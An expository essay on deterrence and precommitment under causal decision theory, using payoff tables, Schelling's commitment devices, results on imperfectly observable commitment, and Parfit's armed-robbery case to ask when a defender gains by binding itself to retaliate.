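# Binding oneself to retaliate: precommitment, self-modification and causal decision theory

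## The problem: a threat that the defender would have no reason to carry out

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Its modern theory took shape during the Cold War, when the United States wanted to deter Soviet attacks on itself or its NATO allies. Strategists such as Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in the 1950s and early 1960s, and many of the leading theorists used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, the political scientist Frank Zagare (2013) argues that the resulting body of work, usually called classical deterrence theory, is logically inconsistent.

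Retaliation comes after the attack, when it can no longer prevent the attack and will often harm the defender further. A defender that considers only the consequences of its acts may therefore have no reason to retaliate, and an attacker that can predict this has no retaliation to fear. The defender might avoid this problem by arranging in advance that it will retaliate whether or not it then sees any point in doing so. For example, it could hand the decision to a machine or change its own dispositions. An earlier act that settles a later choice in this way is called a precommitment, or binding.

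### Causal decision theory

The difficulty is sharpest for an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent lists the possible states of the world that its act cannot affect. For each act A it then takes the value of the outcome in each state, weights it by the probability of that state, and adds up the results:

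EU(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A, S)

The sum runs over all the states S. P(S) is the agent's probability that S is the actual state, U(A, S) is the utility, or value, of what happens if the agent does A in that state, and EU(A) is the expected utility of A.

The formula can favour the wrong act if it isn't restricted to states that the act cannot affect. A student deciding whether to study for an exam might take "I pass" and "I fail" as the two states. In either state, an evening off is more pleasant than an evening of work, so the formula would favour never studying. But this ignores the fact that studying changes the odds of passing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a student's decision to illustrate why the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts.

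Philosophers disagree about what kind of independence this should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* considers a more general formula, with P(S if A) in place of P(S), and notes that P(S if A) could be read as the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act. That reading yields evidential decision theory, which credits an act for any good state it is evidence of, even if the act does nothing to bring that state about. A CDT agent credits an act only for what the act would cause.

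The two rules lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, the standard example. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would take both. Taking the one box is excellent evidence that the million is there. But the agent's choice cannot change what the predictor has already put in the boxes, so a CDT agent takes both and usually gets $1,000. A defender that has just been attacked is in a similar position. The attacker may have struck because it foresaw that the defender would not retaliate, but nothing the defender does now can change the prediction or the attack.

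### The example

Suppose that an attacker may strike first, and that a defender must then choose whether to strike back. The payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 10 | −100 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −100 | −105 |

The attack brings the attacker a modest gain and does the defender enormous harm. Retaliation leaves the attacker with a disastrous loss and lowers the defender's payoff by another 5, to −105. These payoffs are meant to include everything that either side cares about. If the defender enjoyed revenge, or if striking back would prevent a second attack, then −105 would be too low, and a large enough correction would give the defender a reason to retaliate.

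Philosophers of nuclear deterrence described much the same structure. *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), a short paper on the work of the philosopher David Gauthier, calls a deterrent situation between nations A and B problematic when B would like to attack if no retaliation followed, A wants above all to escape attack, and A would rather not retaliate if the attack comes anyway. All three conditions hold in the table, where the attacker prefers 10 to 0, the defender's best result is 0, and the defender prefers −100 to −105. Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, adds the condition that his nation N, one of two nuclear superpowers, sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable way to prevent an attack. A defender with a dependable shield would need the threat less, and so would have less need to worry about whether anyone believes it.

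Game theorists solve this kind of game by backward induction. They work out what the player would do at the last decision, then take that choice as known when they analyze the decision before it.

The defender decides last. The attack has already happened in every state the defender still has to consider, so the CDT formula reduces to comparing −105 for retaliating with −100 for holding back, and the defender holds back. The attacker knows the payoffs and how the defender chooses, so it expects 10 from attacking and 0 from leaving the defender alone, and it attacks. The defender ends up with −100, even though it has weapons that could have made the attack ruinous for the attacker.

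A defender who was going to retaliate would never have ended up in this position, but under CDT that gives the agent no reason to retaliate now. It evaluates only the acts now open to it, and having been a different sort of defender is not one of them.

Announcing the retaliation beforehand does not help either. *Gauthier on Deterrence* describes a nation A that tells nation B of its conditional intention to retaliate if B attacks, hoping to raise B's estimate of the chance that A will do so. But if B knows A's preferences and that A acts on them, the announcement gives B no reason to revise that estimate. Deterrence then looks like an irrational policy among fully rational parties. The paper also gives a stronger form of the paradox. If expressing the intention to retaliate is A's best protection, it seems rational for A to intend to act irrationally.

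The threat lacks credibility. A credible threat is one that its target expects the other side to carry out if deterrence fails. Zagare separates this from capability, which is how much the threatened act would hurt. In the simple sequential model that he defends, where each side knows the other's preferences, deterrence succeeds if and only if the defender's threat is both capable and credible. The defender in the table has more than enough capability. If it built a larger arsenal and lowered the attacker's payoff under retaliation from −100 to −1,000, the attacker would still strike, because it expects no retaliation.

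The argument assumes less about the two sides than the word "rational" may suggest. Zagare points out that most game theorists use the word to mean only that players do what they believe will further their goals, even if those goals are wrong-headed, misinformed or driven by emotion. The defender only has to prefer −100 to −105 and act on that preference when it has to choose.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The outcome reached above, in which the attacker attacks and the defender does not retaliate, is a Nash equilibrium. So is the pair of strategies in which the defender plans to retaliate against any attack and the attacker therefore does not attack. Given the defender's plan, the attacker cannot get more than 0. The defender cannot get more than 0 either, and its plan does not lower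 its payoff, because no attack occurs and it never has to retaliate.

The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard in 1965. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played as a game of its own, including parts the players never reach. After an attack, the only remaining choice is the defender's, and the defender does better by not retaliating. This rules out the peaceful equilibrium and leaves only the one in which the attacker attacks and the defender does not retaliate. In games like this one, where each player sees all earlier moves, backward induction leads to exactly the subgame perfect equilibria.

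How far does this depend on the attacker's being sure of its ground? A good deal. Let p be the attacker's probability that the defender is of a kind that would retaliate. The attack itself does not change what kind of defender it is facing, so this is a proper state for the CDT formula, and attacking is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

to the attacker. That falls below 0 once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A fairly small doubt about whether the defender will really sit still is enough to keep the peace, and real nuclear powers may well owe some of their safety to doubts of this sort. This weakens the argument as a description of the Cold War. It does little for a defender whose way of choosing is well known to the attacker, and it gives no defender a reason to retaliate after the doubt has failed to protect it.

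### What binding changes

Suppose that, before the attacker decides, the defender binds itself to retaliate against any attack and tells the attacker so. The middle row of the table is no longer a possible outcome. The attacker must now choose between 0 and −100, so it does not attack. The defender gets 0 instead of −100. It has gained 100 by removing one of its own options, and because the attack never comes, it never loses the extra 5 from retaliating.

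A CDT agent has good reason to bind itself to retaliate before any attack. At that point the defender can still causally affect the attacker's decision, because binding itself leads the attacker to expect retaliation and therefore to hold back. Binding is worth 0 and staying unbound is worth −100. The same rule of choice thus favours binding oneself beforehand and, for an agent that has failed to do so, not retaliating afterwards. This is consistent because the two acts occur at different times and have different effects. A CDT agent can nevertheless foresee that its later choices will serve it badly, and will accept some loss to prevent itself from making them.

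A defender that binds itself to retaliate starts a different game. Zagare stresses that a game consists of its rules together with the players' preferences, and that two games with the same preferences but different rules may have different outcomes. The defender changes the rules if it hands the decision to a machine, and the preferences if it makes itself want revenge. This does not expose a flaw in backward induction, which applies to the new game as it did to the old and now leads to peace.

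*Gauthier on Deterrence* explicitly leaves aside policies that use outside factors to fix the response before any attack. Under such a policy, the defender has no decision left to make after the attack, so the paradox about intending an irrational act does not arise in the same form. This assumes that the binding holds and that the attacker learns of it in time, neither of which is easy to arrange.

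### Why bother at the last moment?

Commenters on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, discussed the supposition about time beneath *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post that had appeared by May 2012 (a follow-up is dated 25 May). TDT is timeless decision theory, a rival to CDT under which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Such an agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. More generally, the post describes TDT agents as behaving the way a CDT agent "will wish it had pre-committed itself to behaving". Most of the post is about specially designed problems in which TDT agents nonetheless do worse than CDT agents.

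In the comments, one reader asked what would go wrong if someone built an AI that used CDT. Another replied that such a system, in charge of the nuclear arsenal during the Cold War, would have launched its missiles as fast as possible, because CDT agents betray each other in every Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

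Another comment made the argument more carefully, again using backward induction. If a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has any upper limit on its number of rounds, two CDT agents will betray each other in the last round, hence in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The comment argued that there is such a limit because the sun will one day become a red giant. Some other readers doubted that the nuclear standoff is a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. One thought that even a slight doubt about whether the other side was a perfect CDT agent would limit the betrayals to the last few rounds.

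The same comment then described a case much closer to the attacker and defender above, in which a CDT agent faces a "RevengeBot" that answers any nuclear strike with an all-out strike. The CDT agent would never fire at the RevengeBot, but the RevengeBot could safely destroy the CDT agent's cities one at a time, because after each loss the CDT agent would still see nothing to gain by hitting back. The commenter asked why anyone was still alive if CDT had been the gold standard of rationality during the Cold War. Someone replied that it had not been, and pointed to Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, the 1960 book that made precommitment a central topic in the study of bargaining and threats. The next comment granted that a CDT agent would turn itself into a RevengeBot if it had the time, but considered it more interesting to ask why the agent would bother when it was expecting the other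 side's missiles "any second now".

That remark contains two questions, and they have different answers.

In the example, the defender is better off by 100 if it binds itself to retaliate, as long as the attacker learns of this before deciding. Few decision theorists would dispute this. Schwarz, writing about Newcomb's problem, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so, where committing means turning one's future self into an automaton that executes the plan.

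A defender that expects an attack at any second can still benefit from rewiring itself to retaliate, provided that the attacker has not made its final decision and could still find out about the change. This is because a binding that fails leaves the defender 5 worse off, while one that works spares it a loss of 100. If the missiles are already in the air, or the news cannot reach the attacker in time, the rewiring can no longer prevent the attack, and a CDT agent will leave itself as it is.

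## What precommitment is, and what it needs in order to deter

A precommitment is an act, done before the choice it concerns, that either removes one of the later options or lowers its payoff so much that the agent will no longer pick it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes this in terms of a payoff table, where a player commits itself by visibly and irreversibly cutting some of its own payoffs. Suppose the defender in the example has signed a contract under which it forfeits 3 if it holds back after an attack. Holding back is then worth −103 instead of −100, which is still better than the −105 for retaliating, so the defender would still hold back. Any forfeit above 5 would make it retaliate. With a forfeit of 10, for example, holding back is worth −110.

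*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives an everyday case. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying at all. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Without the bet, the buyer could only claim that $16,000 was his limit, which any buyer could do.

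### What precommitment is not

A defender that announces a contract it never signed is bluffing. If the attacker believes the announcement, the bluff deters as well as a real contract would, and if the attacker doesn't, the defender is still free to hold back. The drawback is that a true claim is usually easier to prove than a false one, which is why Schelling advises someone who wants others to believe in his limit to "make it true".

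A warning tells the other side what one would have reason to do anyway. In Schelling's example, a householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, since he would presumably rather not. A defender that wanted revenge would only have to warn. Schelling adds that once a player has bound itself, telling the other side about the commitment is also a warning, because the player's incentives have already changed.

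Deterrence needs an assurance that the defender won't strike if the attacker holds back, because an attacker that expects to be struck whether or not it attacks has no reason to hold back. Schelling compares this with trying to make spies give themselves up, where a threat of relentless pursuit won't work without a promise of immunity for those who come forward. The assurance can be as hard to believe as the threat. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a country might want to protect foreign spies from prosecution, since only they could bring home convincing evidence that the country was not preparing a surprise attack.

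A resolution is a decision about what to do later, and it leaves the later options unchanged. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can intend a useless retaliation, and whether it would then act on that intention. In *Optimal Deterrence*, Brams and Kilgour object to Gauthier's view that deterrence can work without precommitment. They think his reasoning makes sense only if earlier arrangements ensure that the defender will carry out its threats.

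Schelling counts a stake in one's reputation as a means of commitment, and sometimes the only one available. A union that negotiates with many employers can't easily give way to one, because the others would notice. But the stake is another forfeit, and it binds only if it is large enough. It also requires an audience that can see both the demand and the outcome, and that one expects to deal with again. A country that has just lost most of its cities may have few such dealings left to protect, and its reputation might be worth less than the 5 it saves by holding back.

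### Schelling's devices

The simplest way to precommit is to give up the option of backing down. A driver who is going too fast to stop leaves it to the other driver to avoid the collision, if the other driver can see this. Someone who visibly carries explosives that any assault would set off may be safer than someone who could still decide not to detonate them. Schelling connects these cases with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks which party had the last real opportunity to prevent an accident. A party commits itself in order to leave that opportunity with the other side.

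The order of events matters. Schelling mentions a 1957 strike in Japan in which railway workers sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and stopped nearly 200 trains. He suggests that an engineer could respond by setting the train moving slowly, climbing down in full view, and getting back on after it has passed through the station. The strikers would then have to move. They could deter him by chaining themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if they let him know before he jumped off.

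A defender can also hand the decision to someone with different motives. Schelling gives the examples of insurance companies, which will go to court over claims that a private motorist would drop, and sadists employed to guard prisoners. He also mentions a proposal of the time to give nuclear weapons to European governments, on the grounds that in some situations their will to retaliate would be less doubtful than that of the United States. In one of his small games, a player that keeps its own move gets a payoff of 1. If it irrevocably signs the move over to a third party with different stakes, the opponent changes course and the player's payoff rises to 5. Even if the player pays the third party 2, it keeps 3.

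Cutting communication works differently, by removing the other side's chance to bargain, plead or make threats of its own. A firm that passes the debts it is owed to a collection agency no longer hears the debtors' excuses. A LessWrong post on *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* imagines two people who parachute into unfamiliar mountains and win a prize if they find each other. One has a radio that can send but not receive, so he announces where he is and sits down, and the other has to do all the climbing. A commenter objected that anyone who tried to break his receiver on purpose would probably break the transmitter as well. A defender that made this mistake could no longer tell the attacker that it had bound itself.

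These devices don't have to make retaliation certain. In the example, any probability above 1/11 deters the attacker, so the defender could bind itself to a lottery that leads to retaliation one time in ten. The attacker would then expect −1 from attacking, and if it attacked anyway, the defender would probably not have to carry out the useless response. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) study such commitments in general in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*. They find that a player who can visibly commit to a random choice does at least as well as it would in equilibrium if both sides chose simultaneously.

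Schelling wrote about a less orderly kind of chance, in which accidents, third parties or flaws in decision-making put the execution of a threat partly outside the threatener's control. Joshua Pollack's *Thomas Schelling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017) traces the idea to the defence of West Berlin. NATO could not hold the city with conventional forces, and few people could believe that an American president would calmly choose national suicide over losing it. It was easier to believe that a war there might escalate out of control.

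### Ulysses and the defender

The best-known story about binding oneself is that of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He wants to sail past, but he foresees that he will want to steer towards them once he hears their song. The ropes keep him from acting on that later preference. A dieter who bets a friend that he will not eat cake does much the same.

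The defender in the example has no such problem, because it prefers −100 to −105 both before and after the attack. It binds itself in order to change what the attacker does, so the attacker has to know about the binding. Ulysses' ropes, by contrast, would hold him equally well if only his crew knew about them.

Yudkowsky (2010) draws this contrast in *Timeless Decision Theory* with a game devised by the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row moves first and Column second. Each pair lists Row's payoff first.

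| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Row has played No-D, and 2 instead of 1 if Row has played D. Row can foresee this, so it expects 1 from No-D and 2 from D, and plays D. Both end up with 2, although both would prefer the top left corner, where Row gets 4 and Column gets 3.

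Column can fix this by binding itself to No-U and letting Row know. Row then expects 4 from No-D and 3 from D, so it plays No-D, and Column gets 3. McClennen supposes that binding would use some resources. If this lowered Column's payoff to 2.8, Column would still get 0.8 more than it would without binding itself.

But suppose that Column privately resolves to play No-U and Row doesn't hear of it. Row plays D, as it would have done anyway. Column keeps its resolution and gets 1, its lowest possible payoff and less than it would have got without binding itself. As Yudkowsky points out, the effort to bind must therefore both make Column play No-U and let Row know that Column will.

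Yudkowsky says a causal decision theorist could give this reply to the charge of being inconsistent over time, since a decision can affect Row's move only if Row learns of it beforehand. He is not fully satisfied with the reply in cases where the other side can predict the agent's choice no matter when the agent makes it.

In a note, he adds that Column would be wiser to bind itself to play No-U only if Row plays No-D. Row would then get 2 from D instead of 3, and so would have twice as much to lose by playing D. The condition also protects Column if Row never hears of the commitment and plays D, because Column can still answer with U and get 2, the same as if it had never bound itself.

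Conditions matter even more in deterrence, because a defender bound to strike no matter what would give the attacker no reason to refrain. Schelling therefore distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes what a player will do, from a threat, which fixes how it will respond. But a condition doesn't protect the defender as it protects Column. If the attacker doesn't learn of the commitment and attacks, the condition is met, and the defender has to retaliate, which lowers its payoff by another 5.

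### A doomsday machine that nobody has heard of

Suppose the defender secretly builds a machine that will destroy any attacker and that no one can switch off. The defender has bound itself, because it can no longer choose how to respond to an attack. But the machine doesn't deter the attack, because an attacker who doesn't know about it will decide as if it didn't exist. If the attacker acts on what it believes, the defender's payoffs are as follows.

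| | Attacker believes the defender is bound | Attacker believes the defender is not bound |
|---|---|---|
| Defender is bound | 0 | −105 |
| Defender is not bound | 0 | −100 |

The secret machine puts the defender in the top right cell, the worst of the four. Schelling would not call it a commitment in the full sense, because his definition includes visibility. One reason to leave visibility out is that a defender can bind itself completely and still fail to deter anyone, as the secret machine shows. All the benefit comes from moving the attacker from the right-hand column to the left. The binding itself never raises the defender's payoff within a column, and lowers it in the right-hand column. Binding is still useful because an attacker with good information will usually believe that the defender is bound only if this is true.

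Schelling reports a larger-scale example of the same point. Shortly after the first atomic explosion, some journalists speculated that the earth's atmosphere could withstand only a limited number of such explosions. Someone proposed that, if this were so, openly exploding all but one of that number could prevent all further use of atomic weapons. The explosions would have to be open because, after a secret programme, the next country to use a bomb would destroy everyone without having had any reason to expect it.

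Announcing the machine doesn't prove that it exists, because a defender without one could make the same announcement. Schelling notes that a person can prove he has a loaded gun by showing it, but not by saying so, and that nobody can prove over the telephone that a cheque carries a genuine signature. The defender has to provide evidence that it could not easily have produced if it were still free not to retaliate. This may be difficult for a military machine, because the details that would convince an attacker might also help the attacker disable it.

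### When the attacker sees imperfectly

Even good evidence is sometimes wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that a slight chance of error in what the other side observes can entirely eliminate the advantage of committing first.

Suppose, in the example, that binding lowers the defender's payoff by 1 whether or not an attack comes, because the machine has to be built and maintained. The attacker then receives a report of either "bound" or "not bound", which is correct 99 per cent of the time. If the reports were perfect, the defender would bind itself, the attacker would stay away, and the defender would get −1.

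This is no longer an equilibrium if reports are sometimes wrong. If the attacker were certain that the defender would bind itself, it would treat any report of "not bound" as an error and stay away. But then the defender could raise its payoff by 1 by not building the machine.

Suppose the attacker is certain that the defender will not bind itself. It dismisses any report of "bound" as an error and attacks. Building the machine would only lower the defender's payoff from −100 to −106, so the defender doesn't build it, and the attacker's expectation is correct. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which neither side chooses at random. That remains true however rarely the reports are wrong, even if only once in a million times, because an attacker that is already certain what the defender will do learns nothing from the report.

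This result depends on the cost of 1. If binding were free unless an attack came, the defender would gain nothing by staying unbound, and the peaceful outcome would remain an equilibrium even with noisy reports. But deterrent arrangements normally do cost something in peacetime, so this exception is of limited help.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed-strategy equilibria, in which players choose at random with certain probabilities. They showed that if errors are rare, his game always has such an equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the example, the defender binds itself with about 91 per cent probability. The attacker never attacks after a report of "bound", and attacks about 1 per cent of the time after a report of "not bound".

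Neither side can do better by changing its strategy. After a report of "not bound", the attacker puts the probability that the defender is bound at exactly 1/11, so it is indifferent between attacking and staying away. The defender would gain 1 by not building the machine, but would lose about 1 because the risk of an attack would rise by about one percentage point. Its expected payoff is about −1.01, close to the −1 it would get with perfect reports and far better than −100.

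There is, however, a third equilibrium, in which the attack is almost certain. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of how rational players would choose between equilibria, and it selects the one in which commitment works. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended part of the result to games with any number of players. It showed that, barring special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one of the outcomes that backward induction gives under perfect observation approximately survives small errors in observation.

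The case for commitment is weaker if players reach an equilibrium by gradual adjustment. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, modelled populations of players who learn, imitate each other or drop strategies that do badly. Nearly all the processes they studied could lead to the outcome without commitment, and in typical cases it was the only long-run result, even with very small errors. Commitment was certain to prevail only when players continually adopted the best response to the whole population's current behaviour. Oechssler and Schlag consider the information this would require somewhat unrealistic.

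People in a laboratory did better than these models suggest. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a game like Bagwell's for money over five rounds, each time against a new opponent. When 1 per cent of the signals were wrong, 13 of 20 leaders in the first round chose the action that pays only if the follower responds to it, and 19 chose it in the last round. When 10 per cent were wrong, the number rose from 7 of 20 to 14. Huck and Müller conclude that the behaviour of experienced players does not support Bagwell's claim.

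The players' experience matters for deterrence. With the noisier signal, most leaders did not try to commit themselves at first and began to only after seeing the results of several rounds. A defender facing a possible nuclear attack is more like a player in the first round. But nuclear powers have far more time to study their opponents than the students in the experiment did, so it would be rash to apply the numbers to nuclear deterrence in either direction.

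An accurate report can also be costly to obtain. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's action eliminates the value of commitment. An attacker that is sure the defender has bound itself has no reason to check, and a defender that expects no one to check has no reason to bind itself. Commitment regains its value, the paper finds, if players are less than perfectly rational. The result also depends on how observation works. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse 2024) lets the second player get a more precise signal at a higher cost, and there is an equilibrium that keeps the full value of commitment. In either case, the defender would do well to make its commitment easy to check.

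### Agents whose instructions nobody can see

Handing the decision to someone else makes it harder to give the attacker evidence of the commitment. The attacker may know who commands the defender's missiles, but it will rarely have seen that person's orders or the rewards for carrying them out.

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that a contract between a principal (here, the defender) and its agent can't serve as a precommitment if outsiders can't see it and everyone knows that two conditions hold: some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to act in the principal's interest, and the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The principal can then get the agent to do whatever the principal would have done itself. It has no reason to ask for anything else, because changing a contract that outsiders can't see wouldn't affect what they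 expect. A defender that secretly promised its commander a reward for retaliating would be in much the same position as the owner of the secret machine.

Katz thinks these conditions will typically not be met. When they aren't, terms that the principal adopts only to make the agent work hard, or to share risks with it, may also bind the agent in its dealings with others. Similarly, if an army has to promote aggressive officers because timid ones fight badly, an attacker that knows this may expect retaliation without having seen anyone's orders.

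Showing the contract to the attacker doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the parties might change it afterwards. Schelling noticed this in the case of the house, where the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, analysed contracts that principals announce publicly but can always renegotiate in secret. Such contracts sometimes still work as precommitments, depending on how the rival's actions affect the principal directly and on whether a stronger move by one agent makes a stronger move by the other more attractive.

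In the example, the defender is better off by 5 if the commander does not retaliate. After an attack, it could offer the commander anything up to 5 to ignore the orders, and an attacker that expects the commander to accept has little reason to fear retaliation. Schelling suggests making the third party too hard to reach, for instance by placing bets with many people instead of one. For a defender, this would mean appointing a commander it can't contact once the attack has begun, or one who would rather retaliate than accept anything the defender could offer.

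## When the attack is imminent: whether binding still pays

A defender that expects missiles at any second has little time to bind itself and convince the attacker that it has, which makes binding less likely to work. In the example, trying is still worthwhile if it has even a 5 per cent chance of stopping an attack that would otherwise be certain.

### Four stages of an attack

People call an attack imminent in several situations, and the attacker can still change its mind in some of them but not in others.

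| Stage | What the attacker can still do | What binding can still do for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacker decides | Choose not to attack | Prevent the attack |
| After it decides, before it launches | Call the attack off | Prevent the attack, if the news arrives in time |
| Missiles in flight | Nothing about these missiles | Nothing against this attack |
| After impact | Decide whether to strike again | Deter further attacks, if any are to come |

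To prevent the attack, the defender must complete the binding, and the attacker must learn of it, before the attacker's last chance to stop. The binding is complete once the defender can no longer undo it, even if the machinery isn't ready to retaliate yet. The attacker has learned of it only when the news reaches someone with the authority to call off the attack, which may take longer than informing an embassy.

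In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gives the example of the Greek general Xenophon, who faced an attack he hadn't sought and placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine. His enemies may already have decided to attack, but they could see that the Greeks could not retreat, and they could still turn back.

Protesters who lie down in front of a bulldozer bind themselves even later. Schelling notes that their threat becomes fully credible if the bulldozer can stop more quickly than a person can get out of its way. Suppose a protester needs three seconds to get clear and the driver needs one second to stop. The protester can still give up until three seconds before the collision. For the next two seconds only the driver can prevent it, and the protester needs to be bound only for those two seconds. The protester is therefore not bound until the danger is imminent. With a heavy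 train the order is reversed, because the driver has to brake long before the person on the tracks becomes unable to roll away.

The doctrine of the last clear chance applies again here. Schelling describes a period in which either party could avert the accident, very likely a period in which only one of them could, and a point after which neither could. A defender wants to lose its own power to avert mutual disaster while the attacker still has it. But if the attacker launches against an unbound defender, the attacker can no longer do anything about its missiles, and the defender alone decides whether the attacker's country is destroyed too.

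An attacker that understands this may try to pass its point of no return quickly. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling says the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act before the other side makes it. Someone who can't act that soon may be able to commit himself to the act, and a threat then can't deter him. If the other side binds itself anyway, it only makes the mutual disaster certain.

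The launch also changes which dispositions the defender would like to have. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) discusses the philosopher Mark Vorobej's argument that a policy of retaliating is best before an attack and a policy of not retaliating is best afterwards. MacIntosh explains that a policy chosen before the attack can deter it, but afterwards only the harm of retaliating remains. The change actually comes at the attacker's last chance to stop, not at the attack, where Vorobej and MacIntosh put it. Once the missiles are in flight, a bound defender would gain 5 by getting free, so a binding it could undo during the flight would not deter an attacker that knew this.

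### How likely binding must be to work

Suppose that the attack is certain unless binding stops it. Let p be the probability that binding would stop it, and let c be the cost of binding, which the defender pays in any case. A defender that stays unbound gets −100. A defender that binds itself gets 0 with probability p and −105 with probability 1 − p, less the cost:

EU(bind) = p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−105) − c = 105p − 105 − c

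This is better than −100 when

105p > 5 + c

If the act of binding doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, p has to exceed 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. If it reduces the payoff by 10, p has to exceed 15/105, or about 14 per cent.

The defender's expected gain from binding is 105p − 5 − c, where p is the chance that binding stops the attack and c is what the defender gives up to bind itself. If c is 0, the gain is 58 when p is 60 per cent, and 5.5 when p has fallen to 10 per cent because the attacker is about to launch. Once the missiles can no longer be stopped, p is 0 and the defender loses 5 by binding itself. A CDT agent would modify itself to retaliate in the first two cases but not in the third.

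Here p is the probability that binding would cause the attacker to stop. A CDT agent therefore does not count the attacker's earlier forecast as a benefit of binding if the attacker will not revise it.

We can treat p as a product of several chances. Suppose the defender has a 50 per cent chance of binding itself in time, the news then has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the attacker and being believed, and an attacker who believes it has a 50 per cent chance of being able to call off the attack. Then p = 0.1, which is over twice the threshold even though no step is more likely than not to succeed. The formula is slightly too pessimistic here, because a defender that never finishes binding itself can still hold back and avoid the extra loss of 5.

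So far the attack has been certain. Let q be the probability of an attack on an unbound defender, and suppose that binding doesn't provoke an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The expected gain becomes

q × (105p − 5) − c

If binding involves no loss of its own (c = 0), the threshold for p is 4.8 per cent whatever the value of q. If it does involve a loss, the threshold falls as an attack becomes more likely. With c = 1, p must exceed about 5.7 per cent if an attack is certain, but about 52 per cent if the chance of attack is only 2 per cent, because the defender bears the loss in every case and needs the protection in few of them. In this respect, for any given chance of success, a defender has more reason to bind itself when it expects the missiles any second than when it thinks they will probably never come.

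The chance of success does not stay the same, of course. Time runs out, and stopping may also become more costly for the attacker. It may have moved its forces, alarmed its allies or exposed its agents. Let k be what the attacker would lose by calling off the attack, and r its probability that the defender is bound. Going ahead is worth 10 − 110r to the attacker, and stopping is worth −k, so it stops only if

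r > (10 + k) / 110

If stopping loses the attacker nothing (k = 0), the threshold is the 1/11 found earlier. With k = 45, the attacker has to think there is at least a 1/2 chance that the defender is bound. With k = 100, stopping would not be the better choice even if the attacker were certain of it. A defender that binds itself late therefore needs more convincing evidence than one that binds itself early, and has less time to provide it. The attack may in effect become unstoppable some time before it is launched.

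A public statement can at least be made quickly. On 22 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy declared that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere would require a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. Schelling points out that this did not fit well with the administration's policy of proportioning its response to the provocation. But he thinks the declaration alone must have made all-out war somewhat more likely if a missile were fired.

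### A robber who is already in the house

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit gives a case of late self-modification that he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The man orders the owner to open a safe full of gold. He says he will start shooting the owner's children, one by one, if he doesn't have the gold in five minutes.

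Giving the robber the gold would be dangerous, because he might kill the whole family to stop them from telling the police the make and number of his car. Refusing would be dangerous too, because he might kill one child to show that he was serious about killing the others. The owner has a drug that makes a person very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it before the robber can stop him. Within seconds he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and asking him to kill them. When the robber tries torture, the owner says that he is in agony and asks him to continue.

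The robber now has no way to get the safe open, so he can only leave and hope to escape the police. He also has less reason to kill the owner, who no longer looks able to write down the robber's car number. The owner might harm himself or the children while the drug lasts, but he has no gun, and Parfit considers this risk small compared with the risk that the robber would have killed everyone.

The owner takes the drug when the crime is well under way, but it still works because the robber has not yet decided whether to shoot. It takes effect in seconds, well within the five minutes, and the robber can see and hear what it has done. The drug would be useless if it needed an hour to work, if the owner hid its effects behind a calm face, or if the robber had already armed a bomb in the children's room that nobody could defuse.

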